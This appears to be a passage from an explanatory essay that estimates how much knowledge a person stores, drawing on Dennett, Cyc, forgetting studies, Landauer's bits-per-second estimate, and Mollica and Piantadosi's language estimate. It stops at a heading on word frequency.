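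In *Brainstorms*, Dennett (1981) separates information that people can put into words from information they can't. Someone might notice that a familiar house looks different without being able to say how it looked before, although they must have retained something about its earlier appearance. People can also remember a sentence without believing it. Dennett remembered a line from Chekhov's *Three Sisters*, "Balzac was married in Berditchev". If asked on a quiz where Balzac was married, he would have given that answer and been credited with knowing it, even though he didn't count it among his beliefs.

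In *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) doubts that anyone could devise an agreed method of counting beliefs. But he guesses that such a method would show more than 90% of a person's beliefs to be the kind people are bound to pick up, namely truths that matter to them and that their experience has made available. His example is the Greek philosopher Democritus, who had a vast number of true beliefs about matters such as which house he lived in and what makes a good pair of sandals, even if all his physics was false. Dennett is probably right about this, but the percentage depends on how finely one divides beliefs, because counting more trivial truths can make the share of false beliefs as small as one likes.

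### Storing a property once

Psychologists have tested a related idea. In 1969 Allan Collins and Ross Quillian proposed that people store a property with the most general category it applies to, and that narrower categories inherit it. Murphy, Hampton and Milovanovic explain in *Semantic Memory Redux* how this would work. A person would store "breathes" with "animal", and would also store that a mammal is an animal, a dog is a mammal and an Airedale is a dog. They could then infer that Airedales breathe without having learned it. An exception, such as the fact that penguins don't fly, would need its own entry.

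Inheritance can greatly reduce the number of stored facts. Suppose someone knows 500 kinds of animal and 20 properties that all animals share. Storing every property with every kind would take 10,000 facts. Storing the 20 properties once, plus one link from each kind to "animal", would take 520 and let the person give the same answers.

The drawback is that some answers should take longer. A person has to follow more links to confirm that an Airedale is an animal than to confirm that it is a dog. Collins and Quillian asked people to judge simple sentences like these and found the expected delay, but later studies often did not. A rival theory is that people store a set of features with each concept and compare the sets. On that theory, people can recognize an Airedale as an animal because its features include those of animals. Someone who stored knowledge this way would have many copies of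 "breathes", one for each kind of animal they know.

Familiar categories make the two theories hard to tell apart. Murphy and colleagues point out that someone with much experience of killer whales might store the fact that they breathe air, while hardly anyone would store this about robins. To avoid the problem, they taught people new material in four experiments. In the first, people studied coloured shapes with nested properties, where everything brown was also large, for example. In the second, they learned nested categories of invented bugs, and in the third, a tree of invented categories. The pattern of delays that inheritance predicts appeared only in the fourth experiment, in which people learned the hierarchy as pairs of category names.

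Murphy and colleagues conclude that people can store a hierarchy and make inferences from it, but find this difficult and avoid it when they can. The participants had only just learned these categories, so people might treat categories they have known since childhood differently. People clearly make such inferences about unfamiliar things. Someone who hears that a friend has a new kind of dog called a muffelet will assume that it has four legs and probably barks. In the 500-animal example, a real person therefore probably stores between 520 and 10,000 facts, but nobody knows where in that range the number falls.

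The mind may not store separate facts that can be counted. Murphy and colleagues describe a model by Timothy Rogers and James McClelland in which simple units pass activity to one another through connections that change with learning. The model can learn that canaries breathe, but no unit stands for the concept of a canary, and the connections that produce this answer also help produce answers about other things. A researcher could count how many questions the model answers correctly, but it stores no list of sentences to compare with that number.

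Wolff (2016), in *Information Compression, Multiple Alignment, and the Representation and Processing of Knowledge*, applies the idea of avoiding repetition to knowledge in general. In his theory, the brain looks for matching patterns and merges the parts that are the same. From "the small house" and "the big house", his model forms separate patterns for "the", "small", "big" and "house", plus a frame that combines them. These five patterns outnumber the two phrases, but with ten adjectives and ten nouns, 22 patterns would cover 100 phrases. Wolff calls his account of how neurons might do this tentative and partial. If it is even roughly right, the number of things a person can say is a poor guide to the number they store.

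### Guesses, hand-written facts and lists of properties

In the 1960s Marvin Minsky, a founder of artificial intelligence research, guessed that sensible behaviour in ordinary situations would take about 100,000 items of knowledge, and that a million, properly organized, would be enough for a very great intelligence. Dennett thought 100,000 was more realistic as a count of the facts people can put into words, such as that Thanksgiving is always on a Thursday, provided they can also deduce further facts. Neither number came from a measurement. A store of 100,000 facts would hold only about two or three for each of the 42,000 words that a 20-year-old recognizes. That could be enough to know that a zither is a stringed instrument and to name one way it differs from a guitar, but it leaves little for things people know well.

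The largest attempt to write such knowledge down by hand was Cyc, which the computer scientist Douglas Lenat started in 1984 to record what encyclopedias leave out because their readers already know it. Staff wrote statements in a formal language so that a computer could draw conclusions from them. In 1995 Lenat reported that about a hundred person-years of work had produced roughly a million hand-written statements about 100,000 general concepts, an average of ten statements per concept and about 45 per person per working day.

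The project continued for decades, eventually taking more than a thousand person-years and collecting tens of millions of statements. This total doesn't show that a person needs tens of millions of facts, because much of the later material covered specialist subjects, and no individual had to know all of it. The total also depends on how general the statements are, since one rule about all animals can replace hundreds about particular kinds. But Cyc does show that a group trying to avoid repetition could write down a million statements and still find more to add.

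The size of an encyclopedia gives another sense of scale. The last printed editions of the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* had about 40 million words. If each fact takes 20 words to state, that comes to about two million facts, or four million at ten words each. Nobody knows more than a small part of this, but people also know a great deal that no encyclopedia would print, such as which of their neighbours has a dog. Two million is therefore neither an upper nor a lower limit on what one person knows.

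Feature-listing studies come closest to a measurement. Researchers name a thing and ask people to write down its properties, much as Rosch and colleagues did in studying basic-level categories. In 2005 Ken McRae and colleagues published lists for 541 living and non-living things, based on answers from about 725 people. Thirty people listed properties for each thing, and the researchers kept those that at least five people gave, which left about 7,300 entries, or 13 to 14 per thing.

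These lists leave out much of what people know. People asked about a terrier tend to mention what is distinctive about it, and few would say that it has a liver. The five-person rule also removes anything known to only a few participants. On the other hand, one person rarely thinks of everything on the combined list, and people may have inferred some of the properties during the task. The lists cover concrete things, so they are of little use for estimating how many properties people know for a concept such as debt.

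People would also recognize more properties as true than they list. At the ratios of recognition to recall found for pictures and famous faces, 13 or 14 listed properties would imply about 45 to 65 recognized ones. But the larger number would include tacit facts, which the count is supposed to exclude, because people can recognize that a terrier has a liver without having stored that fact.

### A working range of 0.5 to 1.5 million

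No published measurement gives a total, so this is a rough calculation. If an adult has 50,000 concepts and stores 10 to 30 properties with each, the total is 500,000 to 1.5 million facts. The 50,000 is a round number somewhat above the 42,000 words in the Ghent study. Ten properties per concept matches the average in Cyc in 1995 and is slightly below the average in the feature lists. The upper figure allows for properties that people know but don't list.

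The total depends as much on the assumed number of concepts as on the assumed number of properties per concept. Requiring people to know what a word means reduced the Ghent figure to between 24,000 and 35,000. With 25,000 concepts, the range would be 250,000 to 750,000 facts. The number of facts also varies widely between concepts. A person may know hundreds of facts about dogs and only one about zithers, so a few thousand well-known concepts could account for most of the total.

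The range excludes nearly everything a person could infer. A set of 50,000 concepts contains about 1.25 billion pairs. If each stored fact linked a different pair, the range would cover only one pair in every 800 to 2,500. A person could still say something true about most of the others, such as that a zebra is not an overcoat. Counting one such inference per pair would multiply the total by about a thousand.

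It also leaves out four kinds of knowledge that people do store:

- **Personal events.** Remembering ten facts from each day would add about 73,000 in twenty years. Nobody knows how many of them last.
- **Individual people and places.** An adult who knows 3,000 faces and 10 to 30 facts about each person would have another 30,000 to 90,000 facts. Places are harder because much of what people know about them may be more like a map than a list.
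- **Skills.** The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that knowing how to do something is hard to treat as belief unless people have huge numbers of beliefs about tiny procedural details.
- **Relations among three or more things.** "Bees carry pollen between flowers" doesn't reduce neatly to a property of bees. There are about 21 trillion possible groups of three among 50,000 concepts, so even a tiny share of them could exceed the whole range.

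The second case described by Maxcey and colleagues shows how much of a skill a list of facts can leave out. Denis Cousineau, a co-author, had spent 74 one-hour sessions in 1998 and 1999 searching displays for particular circles with spokes. After 22 years without practising, his average speed was about what it had been in the 12th session. Each additional shape in the display slowed him almost as little as it had at the end of the original training. He had to learn again when the researchers gave him new shapes, so much of what he had retained was specific to the old ones. That knowledge would be difficult to describe as a set of propositions, and he might not be able to state most of them.

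The learning rate needed to reach this range doesn't rule it out. To know 500,000 facts by age 20, a person would need to gain about 76 lasting facts a day from age two, or about five per waking hour. For 1.5 million, the rate would be about 228 a day, or 14 per waking hour. Many of these facts are as simple as "pails have handles", and a child could pick up several by looking at one object. The real rate has to be higher, because people forget some of what they learn.

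### How long learned facts last

Courses are useful for studying forgetting because researchers know what the students once had to learn. Conway, Cohen and Stanhope (1991), in *On the Very Long-Term Retention of Knowledge Acquired Through Formal Education*, tested 373 people who had finished a cognitive psychology course 3 to 125 months earlier at the Open University, a British university for part-time adult students. One test asked them to pick out the names of researchers from the course among similar names, many from telephone directories. Another asked them to tell real concepts from invented ones such as "vector cells". People who had never taken the course did no better than chance, so general education wasn't enough to do well.

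Memory for names, concepts and the relations between concepts declined for about three years, with names declining faster than concepts, then levelled off above chance for the rest of the ten-year period. Students with higher grades remembered more. Memory for general facts and for research methods showed no decline. An estimate of how many facts a student knows could therefore depend heavily on whether the test comes three months or three years after the exam, and on whether it covers names or general facts.

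The study tested different people at each delay rather than following the same people over time. About half were volunteers, who may have remembered more than those who didn't come forward. Conway and colleagues excluded anyone who had gone on to study or work in cognitive psychology, but the study's ratings imply that between a tenth and two-fifths of each group had considerable later contact with other areas of psychology. Some of what looks like long-lasting memory could come from this later contact.

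Conway and colleagues describe an earlier study in which Harry Bahrick found a similar pattern over much longer periods. He tested people who had learned Spanish at school up to fifty years before. Their knowledge declined for about six years, remained stable until about 35 years after they had learned it, and then declined again. Those who had taken more courses and earned high grades still scored 80% on some tests after fifty years, although most people had hardly practised. Bahrick called the knowledge that lasted "permastore", and argued that knowledge becomes resistant to forgetting once people have learned it well enough over many separate sessions. Age may explain the final decline, since the people with the longest delays were also the oldest.

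The psychologist Ulric Neisser argued instead that people keep a general framework of a subject and use it to reconstruct the details. As with the zebras, a former student who correctly accepts a statement about memory may be working out that it is probably true, without having stored it. Scores could then remain stable for decades while most of the individual facts disappeared. Names were forgotten faster, which fits this explanation, because a framework is little help in working out what a researcher was called. But scores for names also levelled off above chance, and it is hard to see how people could have reconstructed the names, so at least some arbitrary facts seem to last for years.

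People aren't good judges of how much they remember. At the longer delays, the students' confidence ratings no longer matched their performance, and they were unaware that they remembered course material accurately. Asking people to list or estimate what they know about a subject they studied ten years ago would therefore miss some of the knowledge a test can still detect.

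## A lifetime of learning in bits: Landauer's estimate

Measuring memory in bits avoids having to decide which facts a person stores and which they work out. Thomas Landauer's *How Much Do People Remember?* (1986) takes this approach. Merkle explains that Landauer treated memory as a telephone line from the past to the future. An engineer can measure what a line carries by comparing what goes in with what comes out, without knowing how the line is built.

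Landauer concluded that people retain about two bits for every second they spend studying, which adds up to a little over a billion bits in a lifetime. Merkle considers the total accurate only to within a factor of ten, so the true figure could be from about 100 million to 10 billion bits.

### From test scores to two bits a second

Landauer analysed his own and other people's experiments with text, pictures, music, spoken words and nonsense syllables. Many of the tests used true-or-false or multiple-choice questions, because even a vague memory can be enough to choose the right answer.

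An invented example shows how to convert a test score into bits. Suppose people spend a minute reading a passage, then answer 200 unrelated true-or-false questions about it and get 90% right. Someone who hasn't read the passage and can only guess has one bit of uncertainty about each answer. At 90% accuracy, about 0.47 bits of uncertainty remain, so reading supplied 0.53 bits per question. That makes 106 bits in all, or 1.8 bits per second of reading.

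Now suppose that people who haven't read the passage can get 70% right from general knowledge. They start with 0.88 bits of uncertainty per question, so reading supplies 0.41 bits per question and the rate drops to 1.4 bits per second. Landauer therefore needed comparison groups who had not seen the material.

The result also depends on how many questions the researcher asks. Another 200 unrelated questions with the same scores would double the rate. Unless a test covers everything people could have learned from the passage, it will miss some of what they retained.

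Merkle reports that the rate was very close to two bits per second for every kind of material. He considers the result fairly robust because it combines experiments by many researchers. The agreement is surprising because there is no obvious reason a melody and a list of nonsense syllables should yield the same amount of information per second.

### Seventy years at that rate

Someone who is awake for 16 hours a day has 57,600 waking seconds a day. At two bits per second, the simplest lifetime total is

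2 × 57,600 × 365.25 × 70 ≈ 2.9 billion bits,

or about 370 megabytes. In a 2008 report on simulating brains, the Future of Humanity Institute, then a research centre at Oxford University, listed Landauer's result as 1.5 billion bits, or 1 billion after losses. The institute gives the same rate of two bits per second of conscious time, but no number of hours or years. At that rate, 1.5 billion bits would take about 35 years of 16-hour days, or 70 years of eight-hour days.

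A loss of one-third is modest. If people forgot a constant share of what they knew each year, losing a third of 70 years' learning would imply a half-life of about 55 years, so at 70 they would still know half of what they learned at 15. The table shows how much of the 2.9 billion bits would remain with other half-lives.

| Half-life of what a person learns | Bits retained after 70 years |
|---|---|
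| No forgetting | 2.9 billion |
| 55 years | 2.0 billion |
| 20 years | 1.1 billion |
| 5 years | 300 million |
| 1 year | 61 million |

Real forgetting doesn't follow a single half-life. Bahrick's former Spanish students lost knowledge for about six years and then kept much of the rest for decades. Landauer's estimate of two bits per second already allows for some early forgetting, because the tests came minutes to days after study. But tests after a few days can't show how much people will still know years later, and the table suggests that later forgetting could change the total more than tenfold.

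The calculation also assumes that people learn at the laboratory rate all day, but someone driving a familiar route to work probably learns much less per second than someone studying for a test. On the other hand, the total leaves out skills.

Some accounts of Landauer's work give a much larger number. *Why the Brain Cannot Be a Digital Computer* (2025) credits him with an estimate of 10 trillion to 100 trillion bits. Learning even the lower amount at two bits per second, day and night, would take about 160,000 years. Estimates based on synapses are typically in that range, so the mistake may have come from them.

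The mathematician John von Neumann had earlier estimated 10²⁰ bits, about 34 billion times the simplest version of Landauer's total. Merkle explains that this figure covered all the nerve impulses in a lifetime. Most of those impulses presumably leave no lasting memory, so it is a poor measure of how much a person knows.

### Telling pictures apart with random codes

For pictures, Landauer used a simple model that Brady and colleagues later adapted for their experiment with 2,500 objects. In this model, the brain gives every picture one of *K* codes at random, and a picture seems familiar if its code matches that of a picture the person has already seen.

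The chance that a new picture's code differs from that of one particular old picture is 1 − 1/*K*. With *N* old pictures, the chance that it differs from all of them is (1 − 1/*K*)^*N*. If it matches any of them, both pictures in the test pair seem familiar. The person then has to guess, and gets half of these pairs wrong. The share of correct answers, *p*, is therefore

*p* = 1 − ½[1 − (1 − 1/*K*)^*N*].

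Rearranging this gives (1 − 1/*K*)^*N* = 2*p* − 1. The length of the code in bits, *b*, is then

*b* = log₂ *K* = −log₂[1 − (2*p* − 1)^(1/*N*)].

With 2,500 pictures and 93% correct answers, *K* is about 16,600 and the code is 14.0 bits long. Brady and colleagues report 13.8 bits, or about 14,300 codes, which is the result for 92% correct.

If the brain used codes of a fixed length, the formula should give the same answer however many pictures people saw. Brady and colleagues cite two of Landauer's calculations as support, which gave 10.0 bits when people saw 20 pictures and got 99% correct, and 10.2 bits when they saw 400 and got 86% correct.

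These numbers match two of Standing's groups, but the formula gives less encouraging results for the rest of his ordinary pictures. The last column is the code length divided by the 5.6 seconds Standing allowed for each picture, including the gap before the next one.

| Pictures shown | Share retained | Code length in bits | Bits per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 98% | 10.0 | 1.8 |
| 40 | 91% | 8.7 | 1.6 |
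| 100 | 90% | 9.9 | 1.8 |
| 200 | 83% | 10.1 | 1.8 |
| 400 | 72% | 10.2 | 1.8 |
| 1,000 | 77% | 11.9 | 2.1 |
| 4,000 | 62% | 13.0 | 2.3 |
| 10,000 | 66% | 14.6 | 2.6 |

The code length is fairly steady up to 400 pictures, then rises with each larger set. A 10.2-bit code has only about 1,200 possible values, so almost any new picture would match at least one of 10,000 old ones. With that code, people would have scored about 50%, but they scored 83%. The number of bits per picture therefore depends partly on how many pictures the researcher shows. The rates in the last column are still close to two bits per second, which is good enough for an estimate that could be wrong by a factor of ten.

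The formula is also very sensitive to small errors when scores are high. With 400 pictures, raising the score from 86% to 99% adds about four bits to the code. This sensitivity affects Brady and colleagues' estimate for an earlier experiment by Hollingworth, which had not tested people with new kinds of object. They assumed people would have scored 99% on such a test, and this assumption accounts for 14.3 of the 14.8 bits they calculated. The remaining half bit comes from the test Hollingworth did run, in which people chose between two examples of the same kind of object and scored 65%.

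### Adding bits for detail

To account for memory of detail, Brady and colleagues assumed that each code has separate parts for the kind of object, the particular example, and its state or pose. Two bits for the particular example can distinguish four examples, so a new teacup would match the old one by chance a quarter of the time, and people would guess wrong in half of those cases. This predicts 87.5% correct answers, and Brady and colleagues observed 87.6%.

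The same calculation gives two more bits for state or pose, on which people scored 87.2%. Adding these four bits to the original 13.8 gives 17.8 bits per object, enough for about 228,000 different codes. At one object every 3.8 seconds, including the gaps, this comes to 4.7 bits per second, more than twice Landauer's rate.

Adding the bits assumes that people use different information for the two tests of detail. That is reasonable in some cases, since someone who remembers that a door was open may not remember which door it was. But remembering the handle could help with both tests. Brady and colleagues calculate that the total would fall to 16.8 bits if half of the information overlapped.

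They also point out that asking about more kinds of detail would increase the estimate. Asking which way each object faced might add bits, although someone who remembered the object's pose might already know the answer. A thousand overlapping questions could therefore produce an enormous total without showing that people remember much more.

These bits label the pictures so they can be told apart, but don't describe what they look like. A library can give each of 16,000 books a different 14-bit number, but the number contains none of the book's text. Brady and colleagues note that the code length would be the same for natural scenes and coloured letters if people saw equally many of each and scored equally well. They say measuring the content would require knowing how the brain encodes what people see.

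Remembering what a bucket looked like could take far more than 17.8 bits, but recognizing it among unrelated objects could take fewer than 13.8. If the brain can work out a picture's code whenever the picture appears, it doesn't need to store a separate code for each one. It could keep one bit for each of the 14,300 possible codes to mark whether that code has come up. This would take less than six bits for each of the 2,500 pictures and produce the same test scores.

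### What people remember and what they could remember

Hunter discussed Landauer's estimate in terms of cognitive capacities. Landauer replied in the same 1988 issue of *Cognitive Science* that the estimate concerned only how much people remember.

Landauer's method supports his narrower description, because multiplying a learning rate by a lifetime can't show where memory would run out. Without forgetting, someone who lived to 140 would have twice the total of someone who lived to 70, and the calculation wouldn't show whether the extra knowledge fitted. The total could also be higher for someone who spent more of each day learning.

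The distinction is easy to lose. In October 1988, Merkle still described Landauer as measuring the functional capacity of memory. Brady and colleagues likewise suggest in their supporting material that a 13.8-bit code implies a maximum of about 14,000 unique items. That can't be the limit for memory as a whole, since a typical American 20-year-old recognizes 42,000 lemmas. Their main paper treats the number as a lower bound, which makes more sense because people had not reached the limit of what they could remember.

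### Ten bits a second as a ceiling

A later estimate starts from how quickly people can take in information or act on it. In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, Zheng and Meister (2024) reviewed nearly a century of measurements and concluded that this rate is about 10 bits per second. They estimated how many different actions a person could take in a given time, ignoring variations that don't matter to the task.

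A fast typist copying a manuscript produces 120 words a minute, or ten characters a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, which gives 10 bits per second. Meister told The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, that at this rate the typist could produce any of about 1,000 different strings of letters in the next second. Typists slow down sharply when the characters are random, which suggests that they rely on the predictability of English.

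Zheng and Meister also wanted examples in which finger speed was not the limit. They found them in competitions where people study something and then reproduce it from memory or act on it.

| Task | Information taken in | Study time | Bits per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspecting a Rubik's cube before solving it blindfolded | 65 bits | 5.5 seconds | 12 |
| Memorizing a string of binary digits | 1,467 bits | 5 minutes | 5 |
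| Memorizing the order of a deck of cards | 226 bits | 12.74 seconds | 18 |

The card figure comes from the number of ways to arrange 52 cards, about 2²²⁶. The competitor had to wait until five minutes after first seeing the deck to recall it, so holding the cards in mind for a few seconds would not have been enough.

Zheng and Meister then calculated that a person learning at 10 bits per second, 24 hours a day, for 100 years could learn about 32 billion bits, or just under 4 gigabytes. This is about 11 times the simplest version of Landauer's total, partly because it assumes a longer life with no sleep. Over Landauer's 70 years of 16-hour days, 10 bits per second gives 1.8 gigabytes, five times his 370 megabytes.

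The two estimates can differ by the remaining factor of five without conflicting, because Zheng and Meister measured how fast people take in information or act on it, while Landauer measured what people still remembered minutes to days later. The card and digit records also come from world-class competitors, and most people would learn this material more slowly. Four gigabytes is therefore best treated as a generous upper limit on what a person learns.

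People also inherit information through the genome, which has about three billion bases, each carrying two bits. Zheng and Meister generously assume that every base independently affects how the brain develops, which adds at most 0.8 gigabytes. Even with the genome included, the total is about a ten-thousandth of what they estimate the synapses could hold.

### Objections to the ceiling

Feats of memory that seem to require far more than 10 bits per second can fit within that rate. Zheng and Meister discuss an artist who draws detailed cityscapes after a helicopter flight. If he flew for 45 minutes and then correctly drew 1,000 buildings, each in one of 1,000 styles, he would have needed to remember about 10,000 bits, or about 4 bits per second of flight.

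A harder case is a report of one person who could combine two patterns of random dots seen on different days. Each pattern had 10,000 dots and was shown for two minutes, which implies a rate approaching 100 bits per second. Zheng and Meister doubt the report because no later studies have supported it.

Another objection is that even a glance seems to provide a rich, detailed scene. Zheng and Meister reply that this is largely an illusion, because people see fine detail only near the centre of their gaze. A reader who stares at one letter on a page can identify only a few letters on either side. The eyes do take in over a billion bits per second, but little of that seems to remain available for later use.

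People might still learn from this input without being aware of it. Zheng and Meister consider experiments in which kittens grew up seeing only roughly vertical stripes, which changed the wiring of their visual cortex. The stripes covered about 40 degrees of orientation instead of the usual 360, so Zheng and Meister calculate that the kittens learned only log₂(360/40), or about three bits.

This answer is reasonable for simple patterns that are the same across the whole visual field, but less convincing for knowledge of particular things. New Zealanders who don't speak Māori have picked up a good sense of which strings of letters look like Māori words, and three bits couldn't describe that knowledge. But they had years to learn it, so the example doesn't show that people learn faster than 10 bits per second. Zheng and Meister acknowledge that the general idea of unconscious storage can't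 really be disproved, because researchers can detect stored information only through behaviour.

The ceiling also depends on people doing one thing at a time. Meister told Scientific American that a person who could have 1,000 thoughts in parallel would process far more, and that nobody knows why people can't. Zheng and Meister's evidence for this limit includes chess grandmasters, who consider possible moves one at a time even though examining them all at once would give them a great advantage.

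The neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei raised a different objection in The New York Times (2024). He said Zheng and Meister had left out the unconscious signals people use to stand, walk and recover from a stumble, and that including them would give a much higher rate. But he found the argument convincing for conscious tasks and memories. Case Western Reserve University's *Med's Britton Sauerbrei examines a new study* (2025) repeats both points.

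Sauerbrei's objection matters more for the speed of the nervous system than for the size of memory. Signals that keep someone upright can be useful for a fraction of a second and then disappear. Learning to walk does leave a lasting memory, but that memory could contain much less information than passes through the nerves on a single walk.

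## Language in bits: the 1.5-megabyte estimate

Landauer's total covers everything a person learns. Mollica and Piantadosi separately estimated knowledge of English by asking how much uncertainty a learner has to remove to know the language as an adult does. They divided the language into five parts, made an estimate for each, and added them up.

| Part of the language | Lower bound (bits) | Best guess (bits) | Upper bound (bits) |
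|---|---|---|---|
| Speech sounds | 375 | 750 | 1,500 |
| Word forms | 200,000 | 400,000 | 640,000 |
| Word meanings | 553,809 | 12,000,000 | 40,000,000 |
| Word frequency | 40,000 | 80,000 | 120,000 |
| Syntax | 134 | 697 | 1,394 |
| Total | 794,318 | 12,481,447 | 40,762,894 |
| Total per day for 18 years | 121 | 1,900 | 6,204 |

The best guess comes to about 1.5 megabytes, slightly more than a floppy disk could hold. Even the lower bound requires a child to retain about 120 bits a day. To show what that looks like, Mollica and Piantadosi print a string of 120 ones and zeros. (In the standard computer code for text, it spells "hiddenaccordion".)

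Word meanings make up 96% of the best guess, so the total depends almost entirely on how they estimated that one row.

### A word as a small region of meaning

Mollica and Piantadosi imagine a space in which every possible meaning has a position and similar meanings lie close together. Someone who has never heard the word "accordion" doesn't know where in the space its meaning lies. Once they learn the word, they can place its meaning in a small region, though they may not be sure whether a concertina counts as an accordion. The smaller the region compared with the whole space, the more they have learned.

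To calculate the amount, Mollica and Piantadosi treat both the space and the word's region as normal (bell-shaped) distributions, with a standard deviation of *R* for the space and a smaller one, *r*, for the region. They estimated both using 10,000 random nouns from WordNet. For *R* they used the distance from a noun to its farthest neighbour, or the median distance. For *r* they used the distance to its nearest, 10th nearest or 100th nearest neighbour. They then calculated ½ log₂(*R*/*r*), which they interpret as the number of bits per dimension, and found that likely values ran from 0.5 to 2.

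Their best guess uses one bit per dimension and 300 dimensions:

40,000 words × 300 dimensions × 1 bit = 12 million bits.

The upper bound uses 500 dimensions and two bits for each.

With one bit per dimension, learning a word is like learning the answers to 300 yes-or-no questions about its meaning. Sixteen answers would be enough to give each of the 40,000 words a different code, so nearly all of the 300 bits describe meaning in more detail than is needed to tell the words apart. The calculation assumes that the dimensions are independent. If one answer helps predict another, as knowing that something is an animal helps predict that it can move, the second answer adds less than a full bit and the total is too high. But Mollica and Piantadosi point out that a word's meaning may be more precise than the distance to its nearest neighbour suggests, which would make the total too low.

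### A missing factor of two

Mollica and Piantadosi also make a mistake in their formula for meanings. The entropy, or uncertainty, of a normal distribution with standard deviation σ is ½ log₂(2π*e*σ²), which they use correctly for speech sounds. Since log σ² is 2 log σ, reducing σ from *R* to *r* removes log₂(*R*/*r*) bits in each dimension, or *N* log₂(*R*/*r*) bits in *N* dimensions. But for meanings they leave out the square on σ, so they get (*N*/2) log₂(*R*/*r*), half as much.

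If *R* is four times *r*, the narrower range fits into the full range four times. Picking one of four takes two bits, so the published formula, which gives one bit, is wrong.

That formula would be correct if *R* and *r* were variances, but Mollica and Piantadosi call them standard deviations and estimate them from distances. Their preprint, *Humans store ∼ 1.5 megabytes during language acquisition*, has the same formula, so the journal didn't introduce the mistake in typesetting. No correction appears to have been published.

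Correcting the formula raises the best guess for meanings to 24 million bits and the total to about 24.5 million, or 3.1 megabytes. A child would have to learn about 3,700 bits a day. This total is below the published upper bound of 41 million bits, but the upper bound for meanings should also double, to 80 million.

A factor of two matters little for an estimate this rough. Mollica and Piantadosi modelled their approach on that of the physicist Enrico Fermi, who estimated the strength of an atomic test from how far the blast blew scraps of paper. His estimate was 10,000 tons of TNT, and the true figure was 18,000.

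### Where the 300 dimensions came from

The number of dimensions is a bigger source of uncertainty. Mollica and Piantadosi took it from *A Solution to Plato's Problem* (1997), in which Landauer and Susan Dumais tested a computer model that learned about words from about 30,000 passages of encyclopedia text. The model tabulated how often each word occurred in each passage, then compressed the table so that a short list of numbers represented each word. Words used in similar contexts ended up with similar lists.

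Landauer and Dumais tested the model on 80 multiple-choice synonym questions from an English exam for foreign students. With 300 dimensions, or 300 numbers per word, it got 64.4% right, nearly the same as the 64.5% average for applicants to American colleges from non-English-speaking countries. After correction for guessing, the model scored about 53% with 300 dimensions, but only 13% with two or three and 16% with no compression. Its score stayed near its best over a fairly broad range around 300 dimensions.

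One program did best on one synonym test when it used roughly 300 dimensions. This is some evidence that a few dimensions aren't enough to capture word meanings, but Landauer and Dumais did not measure how many dimensions people use.

Research on people's judgements has produced a smaller number, at least for objects. *THINGS-data, a multimodal collection of large-scale datasets* includes 4.70 million similarity judgements covering up to 1,854 kinds of object. *Aligning MLLMs with the Latent Structure of Human Cognition* (2026) reports that Hebart and colleagues identified 66 dimensions underlying these judgements, and that more data would hardly increase the number.

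The table shows how many millions of bits the meanings of 40,000 words would take with different numbers of dimensions. One bit per dimension is the published best guess, two is the corrected best guess, and four is the corrected upper bound.

| Dimensions | 1 bit each | 2 bits each | 4 bits each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 66 | 2.6 | 5.3 | 10.6 |
| 100 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
| 300 | 12 | 24 | 48 |
| 500 | 20 | 40 | 80 |

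The estimate in the 66-dimension row is probably too low for a whole vocabulary. The judgements covered things people can photograph, and a word such as "debt" may need dimensions that no object needs. Dimensions that explain which objects seem similar overall can also miss the details that distinguish a zither from other stringed instruments.

### Matching words to ready-made concepts

For their lower bound on meanings, Mollica and Piantadosi assume that a child is born with all 40,000 concepts, a view they associate with the philosopher Jerry Fodor, and only has to learn which word goes with which concept. This avoids the question of dimensions. The first word could go with any of 40,000 concepts, the second with any of the remaining 39,999, and so on, which makes 40,000! (40,000 factorial) possible pairings. Picking the right one takes log₂(40,000!), or about 554,000 bits.

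Learning the first pairing of a word with a concept supplies 15.3 bits. Later pairings supply less because fewer concepts remain, so the average is 13.8 bits per word. The total, which is a lower bound, is about 22 times smaller than Mollica and Piantadosi's best guess, or 43 times smaller after the correction, although they describe the two as surprisingly similar in order of magnitude. The lower bound covers only which concept each word names, while the best guess covers what the concept is.

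The lower bound of 554,000 bits assumes that children already have the concepts and only learn which words go with them. A blog post, *How much information is in a language?*, calls this assumption naive. A child might have a concept of water or sweetness before learning the word, but many concepts probably wouldn't exist without language. This is a good objection to the assumption, but the number still holds as a lower bound, because if children have to learn the concepts too, they have to learn more bits.

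The same post makes two objections to the best guess. One is that Mollica and Piantadosi count the bits needed to place a word on each dimension, but none for learning the dimensions themselves. It is hard to say how many bits that would take, but people could use the same dimensions for every word, so even if each took 10,000 bits, all 300 would add only three million.

The other objection, which is harder to answer, is that a simple space of this kind may not be able to represent every meaning. "Debt", for example, involves a lender, a borrower and something owed, and it isn't obvious how a position in space would show who owes what to whom.

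### Sounds, word forms and syntax

The other rows add little to the total, but some of them also have problems.

Mollica and Piantadosi estimated how precisely people know the cues that distinguish speech sounds. One cue is when the vocal cords start to vibrate, which helps distinguish "b" from "p". They assumed that a learner initially considers any timing from 200 milliseconds early to 200 milliseconds late equally likely, then settles on a narrow range for each sound. Narrowing the range takes three to five bits. They allowed three cues of five bits for each consonant and 15 bits for each vowel, so 50 sounds take 750 bits.

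For word forms, Mollica and Piantadosi calculated how hard it is to predict the sequence of sounds in a word. With a model based only on how common each sound is, the average was 43 bits per word. It fell to 33, 24 and 16 bits with models that also used the preceding one, two or three sounds. Because the average was still falling, they guessed that the true figure was ten bits, with a lower bound of five.

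Those two guesses are too low for this method. The probabilities of 40,000 different forms can't add up to more than one, so the average must be at least log₂ 40,000, or 15.3 bits per form. It could be lower only if the learner had to know which strings are words but not which string goes with which meaning. Using 16 bits per form instead of 10 would add 240,000 bits, about 2% of the published total.

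For syntax, they counted the ways to group the words of a sentence into pairs and larger units. "Jill's sister cried" has two possible groupings, so knowing that "Jill's" goes with "sister" takes one bit. An 11-word sentence has 16,796 possible groupings, so identifying the right one takes 14 bits. They added up the bits for 111 textbook sentences meant to cover the interesting structures of English and got 697 bits.

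The preprint gives 9.7 bits for the 11-word sentence because it uses the natural logarithm instead of base 2. The published paper corrects this but keeps the total of 697 bits. If that total also came from natural logarithms, it should be about 1,000 bits.

Grouping is also only part of grammar. "Jill's sister cry" has the same grouping as the correct sentence, so these bits don't cover the knowledge that it is wrong. But even if syntax took a hundred times as many bits, it would still be less than 1% of the total. Linguists have long argued over how much of syntax is innate, and Mollica and Piantadosi think that debate has concentrated on the easier problem. By their estimate, all of syntax takes about as much information as two or three word meanings. They conclude that any innate knowledge specific to language most likely helps people learn what words mean.

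### The word-frequency experiment

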